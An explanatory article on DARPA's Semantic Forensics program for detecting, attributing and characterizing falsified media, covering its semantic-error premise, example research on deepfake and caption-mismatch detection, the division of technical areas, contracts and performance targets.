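# DARPA's Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) program: how it was designed to detect, attribute and characterize synthetic media

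## Why DARPA looked for errors of meaning

Semantic Forensics, or SemaFor, was a research program on falsified media at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA called for proposals in 2019, and the program ended in September 2024. Participating companies and universities built software to detect generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video, check whether an item came from its stated source, and judge whether the falsifier meant harm. DARPA called these tasks detection, attribution and characterization. Most detectors in 2019 looked for faint traces that cameras and software leave in a file. SemaFor instead started from the idea that whoever or whatever made a fake would probably make errors of meaning.

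DARPA, part of the Department of Defense, pays outside teams to do research that may well fail. A program manager, usually a scientist appointed for a few years, shapes each program, picks the teams and oversees them. The agency invites proposals through a broad agency announcement, a public document that describes a research problem. DARPA published SemaFor's announcement, numbered HR001119S0085, on 23 August 2019. Matt Turek of DARPA's Information Innovation Office managed the program, and the agency briefed prospective bidders in Arlington, Virginia, five days after the announcement, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers take aim at new technologies to detect and defeat disinformation* (2019). Turek's slides for the briefing, *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019), cover the program's tasks, division of work and numerical targets, and give its objective as defense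 against "large-scale, automated disinformation attacks".

### MediFor and the three kinds of integrity

Turek was already running Media Forensics (MediFor), a program that lasted from 2016 to 2020 and dealt only with images and video. Specialists had needed a lot of time to examine a picture for signs of manipulation, while editing software was widely available. DARPA's *MediFor* page describes a playing field that "currently favors the manipulator". The program was meant to change that by building a system that would automatically score the integrity of any image or video. Its researchers sorted the evidence into three kinds.

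Digital integrity concerns the signal itself. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020), a survey of the field, explains several traces that can reveal tampering. Most digital cameras record only one color at each point of the sensor and work out the missing colors from neighboring points, which leaves a subtle periodic pattern across the whole photograph. If someone pastes in part of a picture from another model of camera, the pattern in that region no longer fits. JPEG compression processes an image in square blocks, and the grid of blocks in a pasted object usually fails to line up with the grid around it. SemaFor's documents call such low-level traces statistical fingerprints.

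Physical integrity means consistency with the laws of physics. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*, Turek gave the example of a picture of a moving boat, where an analyst can check whether a real boat would make that wake. Analysts can check shadows, lighting and perspective in a similar way.

Tests of semantic integrity compare an image with outside information. MediFor researchers took photographs with reliable records of time and place, looked up the weather, and trained a neural network to estimate temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. Given a new photograph, an analyst can compare the network's estimate with the weather on the day and at the place the photograph supposedly shows, and might find a mismatch even if the picture passes every test of its pixels.

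Semantic evidence was known before 2019, but it was the least developed of the three types. Verdoliva found that methods testing digital integrity were by far the most widespread and represented the state of the art, and that modern manipulations were getting better at avoiding physical mistakes. SemaFor focused on errors of meaning and added text and audio. Turek later said in GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* that SemaFor would go beyond MediFor's search for manipulation and also attempt attribution and characterization.

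### The premise

DARPA explained its reasoning in its official notice of August 2019, preserved on the contracting database HigherGov as *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019). The argument has three steps.

DARPA acknowledged that statistical detectors had worked, but said a falsifier could often fool them with a little more data, computing power or work on the algorithm. GLTR, one of the detectors on Turek's slides, shows why this is plausible. Developed by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Harvard, it marks how predictable each word of a text is, because language models of the time tended to choose more predictable words than human writers do. Anyone who knows about the test can set the model to choose unlikely words more often, which makes the text harder to detect even if it is no truer or more sensible.

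The notice describes generators as purely data-driven and prone to semantic errors, such as giving a face mismatched earrings. A generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading kind of image generator in 2019, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces images, and the other tries to tell them from real photographs. Nobody gives the first network a rule that earrings come in pairs. It has to learn this from examples, which is harder because the ears are far apart in a portrait. Turek's slides included a similar error in text, a machine-written advertisement for a luxury condo in Port Melbourne whose bathroom came "with seating for 2 more people". Each phrase is typical of a rental listing, but together they describe a bathroom that a condo is unlikely to have.

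DARPA concluded from this that the defender had what it called an asymmetric advantage. A falsifier would have to "get every semantic detail correct", while a defender with a large suite of detectors would need to find only "one, or a very few, inconsistencies". Turek thought the falsifier's task would get harder as the fake became more complex. In DARPA's (2021) announcement of the research teams, he called it "a very tall order" to align the text of a news story with its picture, and the picture with the things in it.

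The argument depends mostly on the second step, for which DARPA offered little evidence. Earrings are an illustration, and neither the notice nor the slides include any figure for how often generators made such mistakes. The claim was also about the generators of 2019, and errors that disappeared as generators improved would be of little use to a defender. DARPA seems to have anticipated this problem. In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), a set of answers to bidders, the agency said it was particularly interested in inconsistencies that an adversary could overcome only with significantly better algorithms, more training data or more computing. It also told bidders to explain how they would keep their semantic knowledge up to date.

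### What counted as semantic

One bidder asked what "semantic" meant. DARPA answered that semantic information is higher-level information. It could include elements such as words, phrases, signs, and things seen or heard; relationships between those elements; and relationships between the elements and the real world. A semantic inconsistency can therefore occur within a single item, as with the earrings, or between the parts of a story, as when a photograph of a sunny street has a caption about rain. It can also occur between the item and the facts, as when the street was covered in snow that day.

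According to the other answers, timing and cause could also count, as in a video where an effect comes before its cause. So could comparing a speech with what one would expect the speaker to say. Experts could write the semantic rules by hand, or software could learn them. No team had to catch every inconsistency, but DARPA wanted each to cover a broad range.

This definition is broad and imprecise. A boat with the wrong wake, which MediFor classed under physics, also fits it, because the wake does not match the real world. But the definition clearly separates errors of meaning from low-level fingerprints such as sensor noise. The program sought primarily to move beyond those fingerprints, which DARPA considered "relatively easy for a skilled adversary to mask".

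### The threats and the scope

People have falsified photographs for about as long as they have taken them. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a workshop report that Turek co-wrote, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) reproduce a picture of General Ulysses S. Grant that someone assembled from three Civil War photographs around 1902. In their view, making a convincing fake had come to take less skill and money. When fakes are cheaper to make, more people can make them, and each person can make many more.

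Turek's slides listed three threats that might follow. In a targeted personal attack, a falsifier forges evidence against one person, such as proof of drug use, foreign contacts or irregular finances. In events generated at scale, software produces believable text, pictures, video and sound about something that never happened. The last was the "ransomfake", a term Turek credited to Bricman, which combines ransomware with deepfakes (synthetic media that put a real person's likeness to false use). The attacker makes media that would compromise the victim and demands money not to release it. Turek imagined criminals selling this as a service.

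The asymmetry argument does not apply equally well to all three. It is strongest against the large-scale, automated attacks in the program's stated objective, and much weaker against a patient forger with a single target. Someone who wants to ruin one politician can generate a thousand portraits, discard those with odd earrings and publish the best. Checking one fake by eye takes an evening, but checking every detail of ten thousand fake news stories takes far longer, and a falsifier who skips the checking leaves the errors in.

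DARPA nevertheless set a broad scope. It told bidders for the detection work that strong proposals would handle all four media types (text, images, audio and video), and it named checks across media as a key challenge. The tools were to work in English, though the agencies that might later use them could want other languages. The scope also included fakes made by hand, such as the posts of internet trolls. The second step of the premise does not apply to these, since a human writer does not make a generator's mistakes. A troll can still contradict the facts or write in a style that does not match the supposed author, but DARPA had based its argument on a different weakness.

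It is less clear how firmly DARPA excluded the older methods. ExecutiveBiz, a trade news site, reported that the agency would not accept proposals that used sensor noise patterns and fingerprint technologies. Neither HigherGov's copy of the official notice nor the one the British government posted for exporters, *United States* (2019), contains this rule. Gizmodo's *Government Agency Known for Its Bonkers Tech* quoted the announcement as ruling out "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice", but this was stock language that also appears in DARPA's *Machine Common Sense* announcement, for a program on a different subject.

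DARPA's answers to bidders are also hard to reconcile with a total ban. One bidder described a supposed CNN video that was hosted on a site outside CNN and bore signal traces of conversion between two television standards, PAL and NTSC, and asked whether forensic work on such things would be in scope. DARPA said yes, if the information was available. Turek's outline of the finished system also included manipulation detectors that examine one medium at a time. ExecutiveBiz may have been reporting a restriction in the full announcement, or it may have overstated a preference as a prohibition. The evidence supports the narrower claim that DARPA did not want a program built mainly on fingerprints.

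### Does one error suffice?

A defender who needs to find only one error has an advantage only if the errors are real. A detector's performance is therefore measured by both its probability of detection, the share of falsified items that it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of authentic items that it wrongly flags. The two tend to rise together. A detector typically gives each item a score, and its operator chooses the score at which it raises an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more falsified items but also flags more authentic ones.

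Genuine media often contain apparent semantic errors. Some people wear mismatched earrings on purpose, and a newspaper may illustrate a story about a storm with a file photograph from a dry day. Software also misreads images, and may report that a picture conflicts with its caption because it has mistaken glare for rain. Turek anticipated these misreadings and asked bidders how their systems would recognize them before treating them as evidence of falsification.

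A simple calculation, which is not DARPA's, shows how these mistakes accumulate. Suppose a defender runs 20 detectors, each looking for a different inconsistency. Each has a false alarm rate of 1%, and their mistakes are independent. If a single alarm is enough to flag an item, an authentic item passes only when none of the 20 detectors raises one. The chance of that is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the suite flags about 18% of authentic items. To hold the total to 5%, each detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.26%, and adding more detectors would lower that limit further. With 100 detectors at 1% each, the suite would flag about 63% of authentic items.

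The same arithmetic makes the suite attractive. If each detector catches only one fake in five, again independently, the 20 together will catch nearly 99% of fakes. Among 100,000 items, 100 of them false, they would flag about 99 of the fakes and about 18,200 authentic items. An analyst would therefore open about 185 flagged items for each fake found.

If the suite flags an item only after two alarms, it flags about 1.7% of authentic items and still catches 93% of the fakes. The analyst then opens about 19 items for each fake found. DARPA's phrase "or a very few" matters because a defender who waits for a second inconsistency misses few additional fakes and avoids many false alarms. But a falsifier can now make one mistake without being caught. A real system would also do worse than these figures, because real detectors do not err independently. A blurred photograph may confuse several at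 once, and alarms with the same cause don't count as separate evidence.

The asymmetry argument therefore holds only if detectors are very precise or if imprecise ones can be combined well. MediFor had already used what Turek called fusion algorithms to merge the results of many detectors into a summary score for each item. SemaFor gave that job to a separate team, which also had to combine scores for attribution and characterization.

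## How detection, attribution and characterization were meant to work

Turek explained the three tasks to bidders with an invented news story. The story, dated 1 April 2019 and signed by Bob Smith of an outlet called NewsWire, reports that a "vast, violent group" gathered at the US Capitol on a rainy spring day to protest against cuts in Social Security. An image, a video and a sound recording accompany the text. In the recording, a speaker welcomes people on "this beautiful spring day" and the crowd cheers. Turek concluded that the story did not come from its stated source and that someone had falsified it with malicious intent.

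### From a news story to three scores

A diagram in the slides shows how software might reach that conclusion. The story enters the system as text, audio, images and video, with any available metadata about its source. Extraction software lists the things and events in each medium. In the text it should find a crowd, a building, some weather and a grievance, and in a photograph it might find people, a dome and a sky. The software then has to associate these findings, because otherwise it cannot distinguish a contradiction from two statements about different things. For example, it has to work out that the "group" in the sentence and the people in the photograph are meant to be the same crowd.

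The system can store the result as an attributed graph, a network whose nodes stand for things and whose links stand for relations. The node for the crowd would link to a node for the Capitol and carry the properties "violent", from the text, and "cheering", from the recording. A neural network can instead turn each sentence or picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar meanings. A graph lets an analyst see which properties clash, but someone must first decide which properties to record. Embeddings avoid that decision, but an analyst can learn very little from a low similarity about why two items don't match. Turek's diagram includes both, as well as hybrids.

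The system then compares the story with several stored models. Generator models describe the typical failures of AI generators, and source models describe the topics and styles of particular outlets and authors. Intention models cover polarization, virality and impact. Extraction models record how well the extraction software performs. For each task, the algorithms return a score and the evidence for it.

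The table sorts Turek's main clues by task. The innocent explanations in the last column are not his.

| Clue in the Capitol story | Task | What the system needs | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in the text, a "beautiful" day in the recording | Detection | Knowledge of how people describe weather | The rain stopped, or the speaker was being polite |
| "Violent" in the text, no violence in the other media | Detection, characterization | Software that recognizes violence | The violence began later |
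| Smith normally reports on technology | Attribution | Smith's earlier articles | Smith filled in for a colleague |
| The vocabulary suggests another author | Attribution | Samples of Smith's writing | An editor rewrote the story |
| NewsWire uses images differently | Attribution | A collection of NewsWire pages | NewsWire changed its layout |
| A false claim to come from a credible outlet | Characterization | The result of attribution | Someone copied the wrong byline |

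A falsified story can pass many comparisons. Turek first checked the word "protest", which agreed with the other media, and then "violent group", which did not. The recording contains no violence, but it also contains nothing that rules violence out, so the weight of this mismatch depends on the extraction software. Suppose the software reports no violence in 95% of pictures of peaceful crowds. If it also misses the violence in 40% of pictures of violent crowds, a report of no violence is only about 2.4 times as likely for a peaceful crowd as for a violent one. If it misses only 5%, the ratio is 19. The diagram presumably includes extraction models so that the system can discount a finding based on a record of how often the software misses violence.

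Error rates do not help with events that a piece of media leaves out, though. An accurate record of a cheerful speech at noon, for example, does not rule out a riot at four. Turek warned bidders that each medium might contain only a portion of the overall narrative.

### Recognizing a known speaker

If the speaker in a video appears to be a well-known senator, an analyst can check whether it really is the senator using a person-of-interest model, which learns how one individual moves the head and face while talking. Researchers in MediFor and SemaFor developed these models. Christodorescu and colleagues reported that models trained on about an hour of genuine video could tell the real person from impersonators, deepfakes, and deepfakes based on an impersonator's performance.

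*Watch Those Words* (Agarwal, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of this kind that also accounts for the words spoken. The researchers had noticed that Barack Obama moved his head in a particular way whenever he said "Hi". Software that redraws only the mouth to fit a new soundtrack will not add that movement in the right place. The paper's acknowledgments credit SemaFor "and/or" two other DARPA programs, so SemaFor's contribution is unclear. Most of the researchers worked at the University of California, Berkeley, which DARPA says led one of SemaFor's four algorithm teams.

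The researchers collected genuine video of four politicians and two talk-show hosts, ranging from 2.5 hours of Kamala Harris to 17.8 hours of John Oliver. Speech-recognition software marked the start and end of each word. Face-tracking software measured 25 quantities in every frame, such as the strength of a chin raise, the rotation of the head and the distance between the lips. For each occurrence of a word, the team recorded each quantity's maximum minus its minimum. They trained a separate classifier for each sufficiently common word, about 800 per person, to tell genuine movements from mismatched ones. They made the mismatched examples by pairing real video with the wrong soundtrack, sometimes using a program called Wav2Lip to redraw the lips to fit.

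If x is the list of 25 ranges for one spoken word and θ is the list of weights learned for that word, the classifier's score is 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)), which lies between 0 (fake) and 1 (real). The score for a whole clip is the geometric mean of its word scores. The geometric mean suits DARPA's idea that one or a very few errors should reveal a fake, because a single low score lowers it sharply. For example, nine words at 0.9 and one at 0.01 have a geometric mean of 0.57 but an ordinary average of 0.81.

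The team tested the method on ten-second clips and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine clip scores higher than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUC was 0.94 for Wav2Lip fakes, 0.92 for dubbed video, 0.90 for impersonators, 0.87 for face swaps and 0.97 for lip-sync fakes already in circulation. Training included no impersonators, face swaps or circulating fakes, so the method had learned something about the people themselves. The four older detectors used for comparison all scored 0.50 on dubbed video, because nobody had altered the picture. Some of the test sets were very small. The footage of Oliver's impersonator, for example, lasted about two and a half minutes.

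*Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (2022) gave the need for several hours of video as the main drawback of matching facial movements to words, which seems too pessimistic. Agarwal and colleagues did use several hours for most people, but when they varied the amount, the AUC on Wav2Lip fakes rose from 0.62 with six minutes per person to 0.88 with 1.3 hours, and more video added little. Two other limits are harder to dismiss: the team tested only English speech, and the speakers mostly faced the camera.

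Norman and Farid (2025), in *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, objected that methods that need a custom model for each person are unlikely to scale. Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, partly overcame this by training a single system on genuine interviews with thousands of people. To protect someone new, a user supplies reference videos, and the software measures how closely a suspect clip resembles them, with no further training. The system beat two earlier person-of-interest detectors on all four test datasets. The researchers also found that face shape alone gave almost the full accuracy of the measurements they compared, so characteristic movement may matter less than earlier work assumed. The method still needs genuine footage of the person, so it suits a senator far better than an unknown protester.

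Person-of-interest models also help with attribution. Turek defined a media author as the person who supposedly created an asset, a definition that covered actors as well as writers and photographers. A model that detects an impersonator therefore shows that the stated author is wrong.

### Comparing pictures with words

A falsifier can put a false caption on a genuine photograph. This takes almost no effort, and an analyst who searches the photograph for signs of editing will find none. DARPA defines falsified media as media that someone has manipulated or generated, which on a strict reading would exclude a real photograph next to a real sentence. But in Turek's slides a whole news story can also count as one asset, so pairing a photograph with a false caption can count as manipulating the story.

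In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) studied how hard such pairings are to spot. They too worked at Berkeley, and their acknowledgments have the same "and/or" wording about SemaFor. They took captions and photographs from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post, and used software to match each caption with a convincing photograph from a different story. For instance, a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake got a picture of a highway that an earthquake had destroyed in Chile.

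The team relied on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP converts images and text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. When CLIP had to pick the true photograph for a caption from five, and the other four were random, it was right 97% of the time. The researchers therefore filtered their pairs until CLIP, given a caption with the true photograph and a false one, chose correctly only half the time.

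They then trained CLIP further on the task and tested it on a set of pairs, half of them genuine and half containing a mixture of mismatches. It classified 60% of the pairs correctly, wrongly flagging 30% of the genuine ones and missing half of the false ones. A larger version reached 66%. Five online workers judged each of 200 pairs without using a search engine and were also right 66% of the time on average. They accepted 96% of the genuine pairs but caught only 35% of the false ones.

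The test was designed to be difficult, and more recent models would probably do better. But some of the difficulty arises because genuine news captions often name people and things outside the picture. The model accepted one false pair in which the caption put Mitt Romney and Rand Paul at a rally but the photograph showed only Romney. A genuine news story could have the same mismatch. The word "violent" in the Capitol story raises the same problem.

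Outside evidence can settle some of these cases. *MEG* (Sabir, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a replica of the Statue of Liberty in Japan, used with a false location. Because a falsifier can change the caption and the coordinates to match each other, the system retrieves similar items from a reference collection, which the researchers assume to be authentic, and a neural network compares the suspect item with them. On a dataset with false names of people, places and organizations, the system classified 84% of items correctly, with an AUC of 0.92. An earlier system that used only one reference item classified 80% correctly, with an AUC of 0.88.

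The results depended on finding the right references. In a separate test with paintings credited to the wrong artists, the system retrieved an average of 3.25 relevant items out of five when its verdict was correct and 1.00 when it was wrong. A real protest at the Capitol would produce many photographs for comparison within hours, but for an invented one the system would have only pictures of other protests.

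### Checking the stated source

Turek defined attribution as deciding whether the purported source is correct. Under the slightly broader description in the official notice, which Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts SemaFor presolicitation* reprinted, algorithms would infer whether media came from a particular organization or individual. Christodorescu and colleagues explained that attribution matters to the government because its legal authority to respond to falsified media may depend on who is behind it. Checking the byline only partly answers that question, because ruling out Bob Smith as the author of the Capitol story does not show whether it came from a foreign intelligence service or a private individual in the United States.

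Even that limited conclusion requires a lot of Smith's writing. One bidder asked how developers could attribute anything without enough samples. DARPA replied that the evaluation team would need to coordinate with the developers about the organizations and authors, real or synthetic, in the test data. The developers would have to supply their own training data. This might make the tests workable, but a real reporter who has published three articles would still have too few samples.

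DARPA's *Analytic Catalog* (2024) lists a tool that assigns a news article to one of 30 outlets using the compression of its images rather than its writing style. News sites compress photographs so that pages load quickly, and different sites often do it in distinctive ways. To make a JPEG file, compression software describes each small block of the picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a table, and rounds the result. Larger numbers make a smaller file but lose more detail. The file includes the table because a browser needs it to rebuild the picture, so anyone with the file can read the settings. The developers gathered articles from the 30 outlets, and the tool compares a new article's compression statistics with those of the collected articles.

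The tool always names one of those 30 outlets, even if the Capitol story came from a forger's own website. If it named an outlet other than NewsWire, the analyst would rightly doubt the byline but might believe the wrong origin. If NewsWire itself were missing from the list, the tool could not confirm even a genuine NewsWire story. A version for everyday use would need a "none of these" option and a rule for when to choose it. The catalog gives no accuracy figure for the tool.

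A forger could also reuse a photograph downloaded from NewsWire unchanged, or copy NewsWire's settings. Ordinary sharing is also a problem, because social networks recompress images. *Primary and Secondary Social Media* (2021) describes an earlier system that was built to trace images across several networks but could identify only the last one. The paper also criticizes the use of easily changed features, such as an image's dimensions. Compression settings are among the low-level fingerprints that SemaFor was meant to move beyond, though checking them may still catch a careless forger.

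### Judging intent

In his slides, Turek defined malicious intent, for the program's purposes, as falsifying media "to create a negative real-world reaction". His example was a story falsified to make it more polarizing and more likely to go viral. He also compared the program's goals with the technology of 2019, which he said had limited ability in detection and in confirming a source, and none in characterization.

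For the Capitol story, he based the finding of malice on the number of inconsistencies, the unsupported word "violent" and the false claim that the story came from NewsWire, a credible outlet. Detection identifies the inconsistencies, and attribution identifies the false source. Only the word "violent" bears directly on motive, because it makes the protesters look worse. A mistake about the weather harms nobody in particular, but if every error in a story damages the same group, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation.

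The program's catalog lists a tool called Knowledge Card under what it calls misinformation characterization. A large language model's built-in knowledge stops at its training, so Knowledge Card lets it draw on a pool of small, independently trained, specialized models. For the Capitol story, a model trained on political news might supply the fact that Congress had made no recent cuts to Social Security. That would help show that the story is false, but it would be little help in explaining why anyone wrote it. Other work from the period also gave motive less attention. *An Overview of Recent Work in Media Forensics* (Bhagtani, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) named characterization as one of the field's four questions but reviewed only the other three. The paper came from Purdue University, which led another of SemaFor's algorithm teams.

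Honest mistakes often look different from the Capitol story. An editor who picks the wrong file photograph, for example, produces one mismatch in an article with a correct byline and the outlet's usual style. Satire is harder to distinguish from malice. A satirical report of the protest could contain as many contradictions as a forgery and use stronger language, and it might well be dated 1 April. The source usually identifies satire, since satirical sites publish under their own names, but a screenshot shared without the name removes that clue.

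Turek asked bidders for algorithms that could cope with different cultures and contexts. He also left it to them to find ways to quantify malicious intent that were "both computationally accessible and operationally relevant". DARPA's answers to bidders do not deal with satire or honest error.

Better clues would help, but content alone cannot show whether a falsifier meant harm. DARPA presented the Capitol story at a briefing, without malice, and a propagandist could publish the same words and pictures. The same is true of any falsified story that researchers make for a test. A system can learn to reproduce the test designers' labels, but that doesn't show it can recognize a real falsifier's purpose. Evidence of purpose often lies outside the item, for instance in who posted it first and whether they corrected it when challenged. Turek's design allowed for some of this evidence, since the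 system would take in source metadata, and he noted that social media posts might come with access to the users' network.

Some parts of the design also did not require establishing intent. Turek's list of capabilities includes characterizing "intent or impact", and software can estimate how polarizing a story is without any information about its author. Impact is a poor substitute for malice, because an accurate report of police brutality may also divide people and spread fast. But an estimate of impact, combined with evidence that a story is false, could help decide what an analyst should read first. Christodorescu and colleagues described the purpose of characterization similarly, writing that as AI-generated media become commonplace, the challenge is to bring the malicious items to the surface.

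For that purpose, a wrong guess about motive does limited harm if it sends a harmless story to the top of the queue, where a person will read it, but a malicious story that looks dull may go to the bottom and never be opened. The order could also reflect the political leanings of the language models that help produce it. DARPA's catalog includes a component for measuring those leanings and how they affect the detection of misinformation and hate speech.

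## How the work was divided and measured

DARPA split SemaFor into four technical areas, numbered TA1 to TA4, and gave them to different teams. The table lists the areas as Turek presented them to bidders in August 2019, and the team leaders DARPA named in its March 2021 announcement.

| Area | Main work | Awards planned | Team leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: detection, attribution, characterization | Algorithms for all three tasks | Several | Kitware; Purdue University; SRI International; University of California, Berkeley |
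| TA2: explanation and integration | A prototype system that combines scores, explains evidence and ranks items | One | Lockheed Martin Advanced Technology Laboratories |
| TA3: evaluation | Test data, metrics and regular evaluations | One | PAR Government Systems |
| TA4: challenge curation | Threat models and new kinds of fake | Several | Accenture Federal Services; Google/Carahsoft; New York University; NVIDIA; Systems & Technology Research |

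Some press reports from 2019 list the program's technical areas differently. GCN (2019) and Defense One's *The semantics of disinformation* both reprinted a story from the trade site FCW that treated detection as one area and attribution and characterization as another, and merged evaluation with challenge curation. DARPA's answers to bidders refer to sections of the announcement on "TA1 Detection, Attribution, Characterization" and "TA3 Evaluation", which match Turek's slides. The mistaken list separates detection from attribution and characterization, but DARPA wanted each algorithm team to do all three.

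### What passed between the teams

The TA1 teams were to deliver their algorithms in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The algorithms would return their scores and evidence through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies. The teams were coalitions. Kitware, for example, had seven subcontractors, six of them universities, for a system called Semantic Information Defender (Kitware 2021). SRI's project was titled *Multi-Media Analysis Leading to Intent and Semantic Evidence*, or MALISE, according to the award notice reproduced by SamSearch.

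Lockheed Martin, as the TA2 team, had to combine the output of all these algorithms into a single score for each task. It could not simply average their scores, because a score of 0.8 might reflect strong evidence from one team and only mild suspicion from another. Turek therefore asked the TA1 teams for calibrated scores. A detector is usually called calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are false.

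Calibrated detectors can still err on the same items. If one team's finding is four times as likely for a fake as for a genuine item, and another team's is five times as likely, the two together are 20 times as likely for a fake only if they are independent. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether both teams noticed the same inconsistency, which is a good reason to send the evidence too. Turek also expected the TA1 teams to explain their algorithms to the TA2 team to help with fusion.

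Evidence is harder to merge than scores, since one algorithm might produce a map of suspicious pixels and another a pair of contradictory sentences. Turek wanted the TA2 team to reconcile such findings in one summary and to rank items differently for different kinds of user. A police officer with a forged confession and an intelligence analyst following a foreign campaign would presumably want to see different items first. When a bidder asked how explanation or prioritization might be scored, DARPA told bidders to propose whatever they thought would work best for an operational customer.

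PAR, the TA3 team, had to build tests for this system. A news story with text, an image, a video and a recording can have 15 different combinations of false parts, before counting the different methods of falsification. The testers also had to avoid accidental clues. If all the genuine photographs in a test came from one newspaper and were larger than the fakes, a detector could score well by measuring image size. Turek asked bidders how they would find and separate such hidden correlations. He also wanted experiments on how well people did the same tasks, to find where software could help them most.

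The TA4 teams were to collect the newest falsification techniques from public sources, turn them into challenge problems, and model what an adversary might do next. Google would contribute its knowledge of disinformation on large internet platforms, and NVIDIA would contribute its media generators and its expectations for future hardware. Accenture would assess how SemaFor might serve the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation. DARPA wanted this work to keep the detectors even with or ahead of new threats.

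### Separation and openness

An organization could bid for every area, with a separate proposal for each, but DARPA would not give the same institution both a TA1 and a TA2 award. The evaluation team could not work on either area. TA4 teams could work elsewhere in the program, but those that joined TA1 or TA2 needed a plan for managing the conflict of interest, since they would be helping to put their own challenge problems into the evaluations.

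DARPA separated TA1 and TA2 less strictly than the slides suggest. It told bidders that a company leading a TA1 team could be a subcontractor on TA2, or vice versa, if the arrangement gave the government enough value. Such a company could therefore help decide how the system weighed its own detectors against its competitors'. DARPA allowed no such exception for the evaluators.

In the announcement, quoted by Defense One, DARPA called for an "open, standards-based, multisource, plug-and-play architecture" whose parts later users could add, remove or replace. If a new generator stopped making the errors that one detector looked for, an agency could swap that detector for another without rebuilding the system. The common API also let the four algorithm teams work in parallel. DARPA expected the agencies that might adopt the tools to care about computing needs and to want results in nearly real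 time, but it set no limits on processing time or memory, so a detector could meet every numerical target and still be too slow to use.

DARPA also restricted what contractors could disclose. According to Defense One, the agency would treat program activities as controlled technical information, which is unclassified but which contractors may not share freely. DARPA was concerned that details could reveal the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems in use. The basic algorithms were exempt and might become controlled only after being trained for a Defense Department or other government purpose. This let university teams publish their methods while the government kept its own versions private. A published accuracy figure may therefore not apply to the version an agency uses.

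### The schedule and the contracts

Turek planned four years of work, in phases of 18, 18 and 12 months. PAR was to run an evaluation every eight months, which allows six in all. Bidders expected a trial run after six months. The teams would also meet for week-long hackathons, where the TA4 teams would lead work on their challenge problems. DARPA expected every TA1 team to take part.

The material would become more complex during the program, starting with single news articles and social media posts. Technical information would follow, meaning any article or post about a technical capability. Turek gave the example of a state's propaganda about its missiles. Later tests would use collections, such as several articles about one event published within hours or days of each other. A collection gives a detector more statements to compare, but also more discrepancies between genuine reports, because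 early accounts of a real event often differ on the size of a crowd or the number of people hurt. DARPA let bidders decide whether to judge a collection as a whole or each article separately.

DARPA had advised bidders to assume a start in April or May 2020, 150 to 180 days after the deadline of 21 November 2019, but the first contracts came slightly later. HigherGov's *HR001120C0126* gives 17 June 2020 as the start of PAR's contract, worth $11.9 million and planned to end in June 2024. Kitware won $11.9 million on 29 July, and SRI won $11 million for work until July 2024, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SRI to develop new algorithms to help detect and defeat false information*. PAR therefore had a six-week lead over Kitware, which helped because the evaluators needed data ready for the trial run.

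SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024) records a $4.8 million award to Systems & Technology Research on 7 August. The Air Force Research Laboratory handled Lockheed Martin's $14.8 million contract, which covered work through October 2024, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Unit to Help Air Force Develop Anti-Disinformation Campaign Tech*. These five awards total about $54 million, and DARPA named six more teams. The reports on the PAR and Lockheed Martin awards both mention 37 proposals, so that is probably the total for the whole program.

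The planned end dates fit the four-year schedule, but two contracts ran longer. PAR's continued until 31 December 2024, although its value fell to $11.2 million. In August 2024 the Air Force laboratory added $19.3 million to Lockheed Martin's contract to finish the prototype by October 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024). That raised the contract's face value to $37.2 million, two and a half times the original figure. The government may spend less than that. Defense Daily reported that the laboratory committed only $395,000 at the time of the change.

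The program also changed managers. Turek, who had joined DARPA from Kitware in 2018, was still managing it when the agency announced the teams in March 2021. Later that year GovCIO Media & Research described him as both program manager and acting deputy director of the Information Innovation Office. He was acting deputy director from June to October and became deputy director in May 2022. DARPA's *Dr. Matt Turek* (2022), a speaker's biography, includes SemaFor among the programs he "previously managed", though it also lists him as presenting the program on 13 September 2022.

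His successor was Wil Corvey, a computational linguist who had joined DARPA in June 2020. DARPA's *Demystifying deepfakes* (2023), the page for a June 2023 podcast episode, names Corvey as SemaFor's program manager. The handover most likely happened around Turek's promotion in May 2022, but these pages do not give an exact date.

### The targets

Turek's slides listed a target for each phase alongside what he called relevant baselines. In the detection and attribution targets, the first percentage is the probability of detection and the second is the false alarm rate. In attribution, "detection" presumably means catching a false claim about the source.

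| Task | Baselines | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | People: 60% detection of deepfakes. Images: 80% detection at 10% false alarms; 20% equal error rate. Audio: 4% equal error rate. Text: 90% F1 for recognizing entities | 80% at 10% | 85% at 8% | 90% at 5% |
| Attribution | Camera identification: 78% detection at 10% false alarms | 80% at 10% | 85% at 8% | 90% at 5% |
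| Prioritization | Sentiment analysis: 70–80% F1 | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 85% accuracy |

The equal error rate is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's findings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

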